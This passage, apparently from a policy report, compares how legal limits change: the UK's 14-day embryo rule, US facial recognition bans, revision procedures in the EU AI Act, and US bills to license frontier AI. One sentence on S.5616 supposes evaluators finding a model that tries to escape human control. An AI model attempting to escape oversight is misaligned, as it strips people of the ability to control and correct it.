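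The American record also counts against the strong version of the claim. Federal advisers proposed a limit of about 14 days in both 1979 and 1994, and Congress refused to fund the research anyway.

The limit may have done more to win MPs' support after 1990. The share of voting MPs in favor rose from 65 percent that year to 68 percent on stem cells and 75 percent on mitochondrial donation. Neither later proposal changed the limit, so MPs could support either one without reopening the question of how long researchers could keep an embryo. But the votes were on different subjects, and the public had become more accepting of IVF.

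### What evidence could revise the limit?

A common objection to extending the limit is that it was a political compromise, so there is no scientific reason to revise it. According to the Science Media Centre, Norah Fogarty, a King's College London researcher who favors 30 days, agrees that this is "an ethical question for society, not a scientific one". Smajdor suggests that the limit may only ever have been a "pragmatic symbol" of what the public would accept.

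The objection is partly right. Biologists can establish when the primitive streak forms or when an embryo could first feel anything, but not when it deserves protection. People who think protection should begin at fertilization already considered 14 days too long, and no experiment will change their view.

Evidence can still show how much useful research the limit prevents. In 1990 it prevented almost none, because researchers could not keep embryos alive in the lab for 14 days anyway. It now stops work that might explain some miscarriages and birth defects, so people who accepted the limit then may reasonably reconsider it. The benefits of that work remain uncertain. Smajdor points out that the scientists who predict them also stand to gain most from relaxing the limit, and the limit itself prevents the most direct test of their predictions. Animal embryos and models made from stem cells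 can provide only part of the missing evidence.

Moving the limit would also affect how much people trust the next one. Smith (2026), in *Time Limits for Experimenting on Human Embryos to Be Extended*, objects that the biotechnology industry calmed public anxiety in the early 2000s with a limit that scientists now want to move. He asks what will protect fetuses once they can grow outside the womb. The HFEA and the Nuffield Council would address this concern by writing a new fixed limit into the act. Deech's suggestion would let ministers respond to new findings within months, but opponents would have less reason to believe that a limit of 28 or 30 days was final.

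## Facial recognition bans and moratoria in American states and cities

Most American limits on facial recognition date from 2019 or later, but states and cities have already revised several of them, and Virginia has revised its own twice. By contrast, the UK Parliament has not changed its 14-day limit on embryo research since 1990. The facial recognition laws are among the oldest legal limits on AI, so they offer some of the first direct evidence of how such limits change.

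Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into numbers and compares them with the numbers for stored pictures, such as mug shots. Police usually run it after a crime, to identify someone in a still image. Live systems check everyone who passes a camera against a watch list. Critics object that the software makes mistakes, more often with some groups than with others, and that a false match can send an innocent person to jail. They also object that it lets the government track people. More accurate software could address the first objection, but it would also make tracking easier.

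### California's three-year ban

In October 2019 California barred police from using facial recognition or other biometric surveillance with body cameras or their footage. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1215* (2019) also forbade officers to ask another agency or a company to run such a search for them, and let people sue to stop violations. According to Gizmodo, a police association said no agency in the state was using the technology in body cameras, so the ban was precautionary.

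The sponsor, Assemblyman Phil Ting, relied partly on a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The test compared every legislator with a database of mug shots, and the software falsely matched 26 of them, including Ting (Local News Matters, 2019). The act's findings mention both misidentification and the loss of privacy.

Ting had wanted a permanent ban. After police groups objected, he accepted an expiry date of 1 January 2023.

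In May 2022 a bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate with 19 votes for and 9 against, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1038* (2022). A bill needs 21 votes in the 40-member chamber regardless of how many members vote, so the senators who abstained defeated it. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald editorial *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022) blamed pressure from the police.

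The available evidence mostly supported renewing the ban. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1034* (2023) reports that Senate staff had found no evidence that the ban significantly hampered police work. It also cites a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100 percent when the person wearing the camera was moving.

The committee was considering a bill to revive the ban, and cut the proposed term from ten years to three so that legislators could look again at a fast-changing technology. The bill passed the Assembly and, in June 2023, a Senate committee, by a reported vote of 4 to 1 (Tenth Amendment Center, 2023), but it never became law. Bills to authorize facial recognition under statewide rules also failed. Cramer-Mowder and Cagle (2024), in *Once Again, California Refused to Endorse Face Surveillance*, count three such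 failures in five years, the last in August 2024. Legislators could not agree to restore the ban or to regulate what it had covered, so no law replaced it.

In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that check faces against a watch list. Axon, the leading maker of body cameras, had earlier rejected facial recognition for them. California's ban would have prohibited police in that state from running the same test, but it had expired almost three years earlier.

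### New York's moratorium in schools

The Lockport school district in western New York installed a security system that used 300 cameras to scan people's faces, according to *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (Foss, 2023). The state legislature responded with a moratorium that took effect in December 2020 and barred public and private schools from buying or using almost any biometric technology, including fingerprint and voice recognition. Schools could still fingerprint job applicants and identify employees who had consented.

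Akinyemi (2021), in *Regarding Chapter 2 of the Laws of 2021*, told schools that, under the moratorium, the state's technology office had to hold public hearings and publish a study before the Commissioner of Education could authorize the technology. The Commissioner also could not authorize it before 1 July 2022. The moratorium would continue past that date if the Commissioner had not made a decision.

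The study came out in August 2023, 13 months after that date, and the moratorium remained in force in the meantime. Late pesticide reviews, by contrast, kept the products on sale.

In September 2023 New York's education commissioner, Betty Rosa, forbade schools to buy or use facial recognition until she or a successor orders otherwise. She let each school decide whether to use other biometrics, but required it to consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views first. The order (New York State Education Department, 2023) cites studies that found potentially higher rates of false matches for groups including children, women and people of color. It also notes that there was little information about real cases in which facial recognition had helped to prevent violence. The Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023) presented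 the order as the end of a ban, but the order ended the ban only for other biometrics, such as fingerprints.

Evidence about the technology influenced this decision more than it influenced California's, but did not determine it. According to Foss, the study concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools may outweigh the benefits and advised districts to be cautious about adopting it. Rosa went further and banned it. She put the burden of proof on the technology's supporters, who now have to find evidence of its benefits outside New York because no school in the state may try it. If they find that evidence, one official can lift the ban with a new order, without a vote of the legislature.

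### Virginia's ban, permit and second ban

A newspaper investigation found that some gang detectives in Norfolk, Virginia, had been using facial recognition. This prompted a bill to restrict the technology, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Virginia Lawmakers Ban Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2021). Government Technology reports that the final version passed the House of Delegates 99 to 1 and the Senate unanimously.

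From 1 July 2021, the Virginia General Assembly's *HB2031* (2021) forbade local and campus police to use facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorized it by statute. The first draft would have let local governments authorize its use, but the final text reserved that power to the legislature and so worked as a statutory prohibition. The bill did not apply to the State Police.

Eight months after the ban took effect, the legislature voted to replace it. Several lawmakers said they had always regarded the ban as temporary while they evaluated the technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), although the text had no end date. Republicans had won control of the House in the meantime, but the bill's Senate sponsor, Scott Surovell, was a Democrat, and majorities of both parties supported it in each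 chamber. Surovell argued that facial recognition would help police solve crimes. Opponents cited higher error rates for people of color and the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after a false match. Both were publicly known before the ban passed, so new evidence about accuracy probably had little to do with the reversal.

The Virginia General Assembly's *SB741* (2022) allowed police to use facial recognition for 14 purposes, including identifying crime suspects, victims and missing people. Police could use only software that had scored at least 98 percent "true positives" in a test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory, with minimal differences between demographic groups. They could not track people in real time or use a match to obtain a warrant.

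A true-positive rate measures how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the culprit's picture is in the database for 600 of them. Software with a 98 percent true-positive rate finds 588 of those culprits. In the other 400 searches, anyone it names is innocent. Police get 40 false leads if it names someone in a tenth of those searches and 200 if it names someone in half, but the true-positive rate is 98 percent in both cases. The rule on differences between groups does not limit the total number of false leads either, though the ban on using matches for warrants gives innocent people some protection.

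The California committee's analysis cites Clare Garvie, an expert on police use of facial recognition, who says NIST tests software on clear images, while police often search with blurry or distant ones.

Virginia's law required departments to publish data on their searches every year and a state agency to analyze the data by November 2025, eight months before the law expired. But no department had reported any use in 2023 or 2024, so the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) contains no analysis of searches and no recommendations on accuracy or training.

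The agency surveyed police departments to find out why. Of the 154 that gave usable answers, 151 had not used the technology. Two of the other three had withheld their data to protect investigations, and one did not know it had to report. Among the departments that had never considered facial recognition, 67 said they lacked the money and 57 gave no particular reason. Only a few mentioned difficulty complying with the state's rules. The restrictions were therefore probably not the main obstacle, and allowing the technology did not by itself produce information about it.

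Virginia's 2022 act permitting police to use facial recognition expired on 1 July 2026, and the 2021 ban returned. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows the 2021 wording in force again for campus police, and the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026) lists the whole 2022 act as expiring, including the part for local police. Because Virginia's expiry date applied to the permission, it restored a restriction, whereas California's had ended one.

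The expiry loosened the law for one agency, the State Police. The original ban never covered them, but the 2022 act had limited their use of facial recognition and prohibited them from tracking people in real time. That prohibition lapsed along with the act's permission for other agencies to use the technology. The State Police had stopped using their facial recognition software in March 2024.

### New Orleans

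In November 2020, after years of denials, the New Orleans police admitted they had been using facial recognition through state and federal agencies. The city council banned it the following month, along with software for predicting crimes.

Murders in New Orleans rose from about 120 in 2019 to almost 220 in 2021. In early 2022 Mayor LaToya Cantrell asked the council to lift the city's facial recognition ban, and in July the council voted 4 to 2 to let police request searches when investigating violent crimes. Five of its seven members had taken office that January. Police had to send images to a state center, where trained examiners would check any match, and had to report their searches to the council. The ordinance still barred police from using facial recognition for general surveillance.

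The murder figures did not show whether the software would help solve crimes. The first useful evidence came later, from reports the new ordinance required. Politico found in 2023 that police had run 15 searches in roughly the first year. Nine produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. Fifteen searches are too few for a reliable error rate, but they gave little support to the claim that the ban had been holding back investigations.

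In a more serious failure, police in Georgia jailed Randal Reid for almost a week in November 2022 on Louisiana warrants that relied on a false facial recognition match. One warrant came from Jefferson Parish, which borders New Orleans. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana. The New Orleans council did not restore its ban after the case.

A private network soon went further than the ordinance allowed. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that Project NOLA, a nonprofit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras, had been sending live alerts to police officers' phones since early 2023. The alerts had contributed to at least 34 arrests. The council's reports left out these searches because officers did not request them through the state center. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had paused the alerts in April while the department checked whether they were legal.

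Three days before the Post's article, ten men escaped from the city jail, and Project NOLA's cameras helped police catch one of them. Council members then considered an ordinance to legalize live alerts, a use that the EU's AI Act tightly restricts. Opponents could cite two years of alerts outside the rules and supporters the arrests, but neither side had a count of how often the cameras had flagged the wrong person.

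### San Francisco and the bans that lasted

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first major American city to ban facial recognition by city departments, in an 8 to 1 vote of its Board of Supervisors. The board amended the ordinance within the year, after officials realized it covered city phones that unlock by recognizing the owner's face. In March 2024 voters loosened the approval rules for new police surveillance technology, but the facial recognition ban stayed in the city code. Oakland, Berkeley, Santa Cruz and Alameda also passed bans, according to the California committee.

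Some police officers have found ways around these laws. The committee mentions a 2020 gun case in which San Francisco officers may have relied on another agency's facial recognition search. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that the city's police had asked outside agencies for searches at least five times since the ban. These workarounds may help explain why the bans have lasted, since police have less reason to campaign against a rule they can avoid in important cases. City and state laws also do not bind federal agents, who in 2025 began scanning people's faces with the phone app Mobile Fortify.

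### Do the reversals refute the ratchet?

| Revision | Time in force before it | Main cause | Role of evidence about the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2023 | 3 years | Expiry date and police opposition to renewal | Small; most of it favored renewal |
| New York, 2023 | 2 years and 9 months | A study that the law required | Substantial, but from research elsewhere |
| Virginia, 2022 | 10 months | Belief that the tool would help solve crimes | Small |
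| Virginia, 2026 | 4 years | Expiry date | None; departments had reported no use |
| New Orleans, 2022 | 19 months | Rising murders | Small |

These cases rule out a strong version of the ratchet claim, that governments almost never remove a restriction. Virginia's legislators passed a ban almost unanimously, and its replacement became law ten months after the ban took effect. But the ratchet describes a tendency, and these four laws attracted attention because legislators revised them, so they can't show how often bans survive. Two of the four places also still have bans, New York on facial recognition in schools and Virginia on its use by local police.

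The alternative reading is that local ordinances are easier to change than national statutes, and procedurally they are. In the earlier gridlock example, two pivotal legislators kept the law at 60. A council that decides by simple majority can move the law to the middle member's preference of 52 if the mayor agrees. In New Orleans, the mayor had asked for the change, and four votes were enough.

Yet of the four, only New Orleans acted by local ordinance. The others were states, where a bill normally needs the approval of two chambers and the governor, though without the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule. San Francisco's board could also have repealed its ban by a simple majority and did not, so the easy procedure explains how New Orleans could act quickly but not why it wanted to.

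Fear of blame probably explains more. It usually discourages officials from lifting restrictions, but it can encourage them to lift those on facial recognition. A council that keeps a ban while murders rise may be blamed for every unsolved case, whereas the people whom a false match would harm are few and do not know in advance who they are. Police departments are also well organized and have regular access to lawmakers. Restrictions can therefore be progressively loosened even when the evidence about the technology has hardly changed.

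A national AI law could face similar pressure if opponents could point to visible harm it had caused, such as crimes that police failed to solve. But they would usually need 60 votes in the Senate to repeal or weaken it, unless Congress had given the law an expiry date or an agency the power to relax it. The reversals in Virginia and New Orleans are therefore a poor guide to how long a federal reversal would take.

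## Prohibited and high-risk uses in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places except for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person. Lifting this ban would take new EU legislation, whereas the New Orleans city council could legalize live facial recognition for the police by passing an ordinance. The Commission can revise some other parts of the act more easily, using delegated acts to change the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the compute threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk. It does not appear to have used either power yet. The main revision so far, the Digital Omnibus on AI of July 2026, was a new law that added two bans and postponed most duties for high-risk systems.

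### What the act restricts

The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions apply in stages. The bans in Article 5 were among the first to apply, on 2 February 2025. They cover practices that legislators considered incompatible with fundamental rights, such as manipulating people in ways that cause them significant harm, or reading employees' emotions at work for reasons other than health or safety.

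Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. A company may sell software that screens job applicants, for example, but it has to manage the risks, use suitable training data and let people oversee the system. For most of these uses the company checks its own compliance, and only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. The rules are therefore looser than a permit regime, but like one, they apply before anyone has shown that a particular product does harm. Annex I covers a second group of high-risk systems, which are used in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and toys.

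The act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The developer then has to test the model for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

### Changing a ban

Only Parliament and the Council can add, narrow or lift a ban, and they need a Commission proposal to do so. Under the review clause, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 112*, the Commission must assess every year whether the bans or the high-risk uses need amending and report its findings to Parliament and the Council. It must also propose any necessary amendments, but it decides whether any are needed.

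The act gives no criteria for adding a ban, so the European Commission set its own in its first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). The Commission looks for practices that undermine EU values or fundamental rights and fall outside the existing bans, then checks whether other EU laws already address them. It set no test for lifting a ban. Adding and lifting a ban require the same votes, but the yearly review is designed mainly to find gaps, so it is more likely to lead to tighter rules than looser ones.

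### Changing the high-risk list

*Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to add a use to Annex III if it falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission may remove a use only if it no longer poses any significant risk and removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

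Suppose officials score risk from 0 to 10. The least risky use on the list scores 5, and they consider anything below 2 insignificant. A new use that scores 3 is too safe to add, but a listed use whose score later drops to 3 is still too risky to remove. Loosening the list is therefore harder than tightening it, even though both require a delegated act.

The Commission first gathers evidence on eleven criteria, including how widely people use the system, how easily they can avoid it and what benefits it brings. It can add a use because of "significant concerns" about likely harm, even without proof of past harm. After it adopts the delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, a month longer than usual, and either can extend the period by three more months.

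In its 2026 report, the European Commission described the first condition for removal as showing that a use "no longer poses a high risk of harm". This is easier to meet than the condition in the act, which keeps a use on the list if it poses a significant risk, even if that risk is moderate. If the Commission relies on its own wording to remove a use, opponents will have a good argument in court.

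If a company's system performs a listed use but poses no significant risk, the company can in some cases exempt it without waiting for the use to be removed from the list, as long as it documents its reasoning and registers the system. This makes the strict removal test less burdensome, but it also lets companies make many of the first decisions about what the list covers.

The Commission can't add a ninth area itself, because that would take new legislation. Its first required review of the areas isn't due until August 2028, and later reviews are due every four years. This could matter for chatbots that offer mental health support. One member state suggested treating them as high-risk, but the Commission found that most do not fit any listed use, and it is doubtful that they fit any of the eight areas.

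The Commission received these powers for five years from August 2024. Unlike powers under a sunset clause, they renew automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either body can also revoke them at any time.

It isn't clear whether the Commission can amend Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, yet. Article 7 belongs to the part of the act that the Omnibus postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its start date as December 2027. In its report, the Commission assumes that it can revise the rules before they apply. If that date is right, the Omnibus postponed the power to tighten the list along with the duties.

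### Changing the compute threshold

The act sets no separate tests for loosening and tightening the compute threshold. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold as technology develops. The Commission can raise the threshold to loosen the rule or lower it to tighten the rule, using the same procedure as for Annex III. The word "shall" suggests a duty, but there is no deadline.

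A fixed compute threshold becomes stricter over time if regulators don't update it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. Experts and national governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026, while work on the other criteria for systemic risk had dropped in priority.

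The threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model that does pose such risk, even if it falls below the threshold. These case-by-case decisions can correct mistakes, but if most models above the threshold turn out to be ordinary, reviewing them one at a time will take up staff that the Commission needs for the dangerous ones.

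### The first yearly review

The first review was due in August 2025. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI Act's bans, high-risk use cases first review expected in April* that the Commission had missed that deadline. The Commission sent its findings to Parliament and the Council on 20 May 2026, more than nine months late.

Most of the national governments that took part thought it too early to change either list. A public consultation in mid-2025 drew 547 responses. Just over 10 percent proposed new bans, and about 20 percent wanted additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted people who skipped these questions as satisfied with the lists, so the figures understate the demand for change among those who had an opinion.

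The Commission also reviewed 3,791 incidents in an OECD database compiled from public sources, mainly news reports. It selected about 1,100 of them (30 percent) for closer study, and about two-thirds of those involved practices that Article 5 bans or that might deserve a ban. The database consists of brief summaries that nobody has fully verified, so it is more useful for identifying kinds of harm than for measuring how common they are. It also covered incidents only up to May 2025, a year before the report.

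The review led to no change in Annex III. The Commission put a long list of uses under observation, including debt collection, tenant screening, mental health chatbots and political disinformation. It found one clear gap in Article 5, which did not cover AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of real people. The ban on manipulation did not apply because these tools do not manipulate their victims into doing anything.

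By then, legislators were already working to ban sexual deepfakes. In March, the Commission had told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover them, and Parliament's committees voted that month to add a ban. The report came too late to have started this process, though the review may have helped the legislators' case.

The Commission expects better evidence for the high-risk list once the duties apply and authorities have some experience of enforcing them. But the Omnibus has delayed those duties, so the reviews due in 2025, 2026 and 2027 all fall before any Annex III duty begins. Under the original timetable, the 2027 review could have used a year of experience.

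### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus took just over eight months, from November 2025 to July 2026. Parliament's committees approved their version on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The full Parliament adopted the final text on 16 June, and it entered into force six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun.

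| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Official test programs ("sandboxes") in each country | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

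The Commission had proposed delaying the Annex III duties until six months after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, but no later than 2 December 2027. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept the final date. If the Commission had confirmed this readiness in January 2027, its version would have started the duties in July, five months earlier than they will now begin.

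But the condition would also have rewarded delay in finishing the standards. The bodies that write them rely heavily on experts from companies, some of which will have to comply. Those companies have less reason to finish the standards if the duties don't apply until the standards are ready, just as automatic extensions gave pesticide makers less reason to finish safety studies. With a fixed date, late standards don't postpone the duties further unless legislators vote to do so.

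The postponement will leave some high-risk systems exempt after 2027. The original act exempts systems that are on the market before the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. The later start date extends this exemption to systems that companies first sell in the extra 16 months. If they launch 100 such systems a month and significantly redesign a quarter of them each year, the delay adds 1,600 exempt systems, and 900 of those will still be exempt two years later. Companies update software often, so the real number may fall faster, depending on what counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

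The Omnibus also loosened some duties permanently. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it. A narrower definition of "safety component" takes some AI in machines and other products out of the high-risk category.

It also gave the Commission a new power that can only loosen the act. The Commission can limit the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in products where another EU product law already provides equal protection, provided that overall protection does not fall. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts for this purpose by 2 August 2027. The Commission's powers to add high-risk uses and to change the compute threshold have no such deadline. The first delegated acts to change companies' duties under the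 AI Act may therefore reduce them.

### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The Commission proposed the Omnibus to relax the act, but legislators also used it to add restrictions. Some national governments and members of Parliament pushed for a ban on sexual deepfakes, which the Commission had not proposed. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who led Parliament's work on the bill, with the push. British scientists hesitate to reopen the law on embryos because they worry that legislators would tighten it too.

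Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A company breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if its system lacks reasonable safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without major technical changes. A user breaks it only by using a system to make the material.

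A general image generator with adequate safeguards therefore remains legal. According to the European Parliament and Council, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. As safeguards improve, companies will have to do more to stay within the law, without any amendment to Article 5. A ban that only legislation can change may still adapt to new evidence if legislators write it around a standard that courts and regulators can update. But companies then have less certainty about what is legal.

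The ban also allows research. Companies may still develop the underlying ability to generate images, and where national law permits, evaluators may test whether a system will produce child abuse material.

The amendment took effect a little over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus. That is fast for a statutory prohibition, but it helped that the ban was added to a bill legislators needed to finish by August.

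### Was the postponement justified?

The official reasons for the delay are that the technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Without the delay, companies would have had to interpret broad requirements on their own, and perhaps redo the work once the standards appeared. Banks were among those that welcomed the extra time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). On this view, legislators corrected a practical problem before companies had spent money on the wrong preparations.

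Critics see the delay as a concession to industry and the United States. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, publicly asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The following month, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. The Commission proposed the delay that November. Parliament's first draft made only minor changes to the Commission's plan, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. Campaigners still worry about enforcement, and Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups urged EU leaders in November to fully support it.

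The critics are right that no new evidence about risk supported the delay. The Omnibus does not claim that hiring software or predictive policing turned out to be safer than legislators had thought, and it commits to keeping the same level of protection. But the standards were late, and that alone would have justified some delay. The timing of the outside pressure suggests it had some influence, though it can't show what would have happened without the pressure. Pressure more plausibly explains the permanent changes, such as the weaker duty on staff training, because the late standards gave no reason for them.

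It was also a convenient time to loosen the rules, because few companies, auditors or consultants depended on them yet. Most of the people the rules would protect, such as job applicants rejected by faulty software, don't know they are affected.

If the standards are still not ready in 2027, the Commission could again need an amendment to stop the Annex III duties from beginning that December. It would have to propose the amendment by about the end of March if adoption took as long as it did for the Omnibus.

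## Proposals to license frontier AI in the United States

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents, but not to get approval before releasing them. The United States has no federal law this demanding. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed rules ranging from public disclosure to a full permit regime. As of December 2026, three of the latest bills would let the government block a dangerous model, but none of these proposals has become law.

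### From submission to approval

The proposals differ mainly in what happens when a model does badly in testing or the agency does nothing. Suppose tests show that a new model gives useful help with designing a biological weapon. If developers only have to submit models for testing, the government learns this, but the developer may still release the model. An agency veto or a permit regime would let the agency stop the release, but only a permit regime would also delay safe models when the agency is slow.

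The lightest proposals do not impose even a duty to submit. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor to check it. The government would license the auditors but not the models. It could fine a developer up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules, but the summary describes no power to stop a release because a model is dangerous. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced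 AI.

In July, Obernolte, Trahan and four others introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which took a similar approach. It combined audits, incident reports and risk assessments with uniform national standards, and its duties increased with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed S.2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The bill would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing program and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully could release its model however badly the tests went, so the bill stops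 short of requiring a permit.

In September 2026, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill that would have given the government access to new models 45 days before their release. Senators can pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, but a single objection prevents this. Early access lets officials find a problem and warn the developer, but it is a weaker tool than the power to refuse a release. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, promised to keep pushing the bill. Two of Warner's less controversial bills passed the Senate at about the same time.

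The clearest agency veto is in S.5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), which the Republican Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in December 2024. It would let a new office in the Commerce Department prohibit a release that threatened national security. Cruz, Senate majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a similar power in 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that their draft would also create a duty of care and let companies challenge a decision in federal court. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

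In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed a framework under which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would need a license from an independent oversight body. To keep it, they would have to test models before release, manage risks and report incidents. The framework was only a page long and left out thresholds, deadlines, appeals and any expiry date. It also left unclear whether each new model would need its own approval or one license would cover everything a company made.

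*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that appeared after the November elections. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. A revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, from two House Democrats and a Republican, would set such standards, place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release.

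| Default | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Release after disclosure, with audits | Great American AI Act draft; FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| Release after submitting to tests or giving access | S.2938; the 45-day bill |
| Release unless the government blocks it | S.5616; the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft; revised FRONTIER Act; SAFE AI Act, which adds binding standards |
| No release without a license or approval | Blumenthal–Hawley framework; MONITOR Act |

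### Deadlines, appeals and expiry dates

Of these proposals, S.5616 has the most detailed procedure:

1. The developer tests its model with an evaluation that the new office has designed, then notifies the office and sends it the results.
2. The head of the office, an under secretary, may open a review and has 90 days to finish it.
3. If the review finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce the risks, the under secretary may prohibit the release and must explain why.
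4. The developer can submit new material for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Either step can take up to 90 days.

A developer that added better safeguards could therefore have a prohibition lifted within about three months, without a change in the law. Tightening restrictions would be harder because the bill has no procedure for reviewing a model already in use. A review begins only when a developer gives notice of a planned release or asks for another look at a prohibited model.

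S.5616 also does not expressly require a developer to wait for the review before releasing a model. It requires notice before a release and forbids releasing a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but leaves the timelines to later regulations. Without a regulation setting a waiting period, a developer might release a model the day after giving notice. The American drug law of 1938, by contrast, kept a new drug off the market during the review period.

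The office is also limited to testing for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. If evaluators found that a model tried to escape human control, they could not block it on that ground alone, and Congress would have to pass another law to add that risk to the list.

S.5616 has no expiry date, whereas the testing program in S.2938 would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including possible licensing requirements, and then update it every year. Congress would not have to vote on the plan. The sunset clause applies to the program but not to the ban on releasing a model without taking part in it. A court would probably hold that the ban ended with the program, but the bill could avoid the question by giving both the same expiry date.

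The Great American AI Act draft would override state laws aimed specifically at developing AI models, but only for three years. If Congress did nothing more, the states would then regain the power to apply such laws, while the federal duties would continue. Companies that wanted a single national rule would need a new law, which would give supporters of stricter federal rules bargaining power.

### How a compute threshold ages

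S.5616 covers models that were trained with more than 10^26 operations, are available to American users, and are either general-purpose or designed for one of the listed risk areas. The Commerce Secretary would send Congress any recommended changes to this definition at least every two years. Only Congress could adopt them, whereas the European Commission can change the EU's threshold by delegated act.

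A fixed threshold becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, an almost threefold fall each year. Suppose that, when the law takes effect, training a model that can help a novice make a dangerous virus requires 10^26 operations.

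| Years after the law takes effect | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

After three years, a developer could train the same model with less than 4 percent of the threshold and would not have to notify anyone. To keep covering that model, Congress would need to lower the threshold to 1/27 of its original level.

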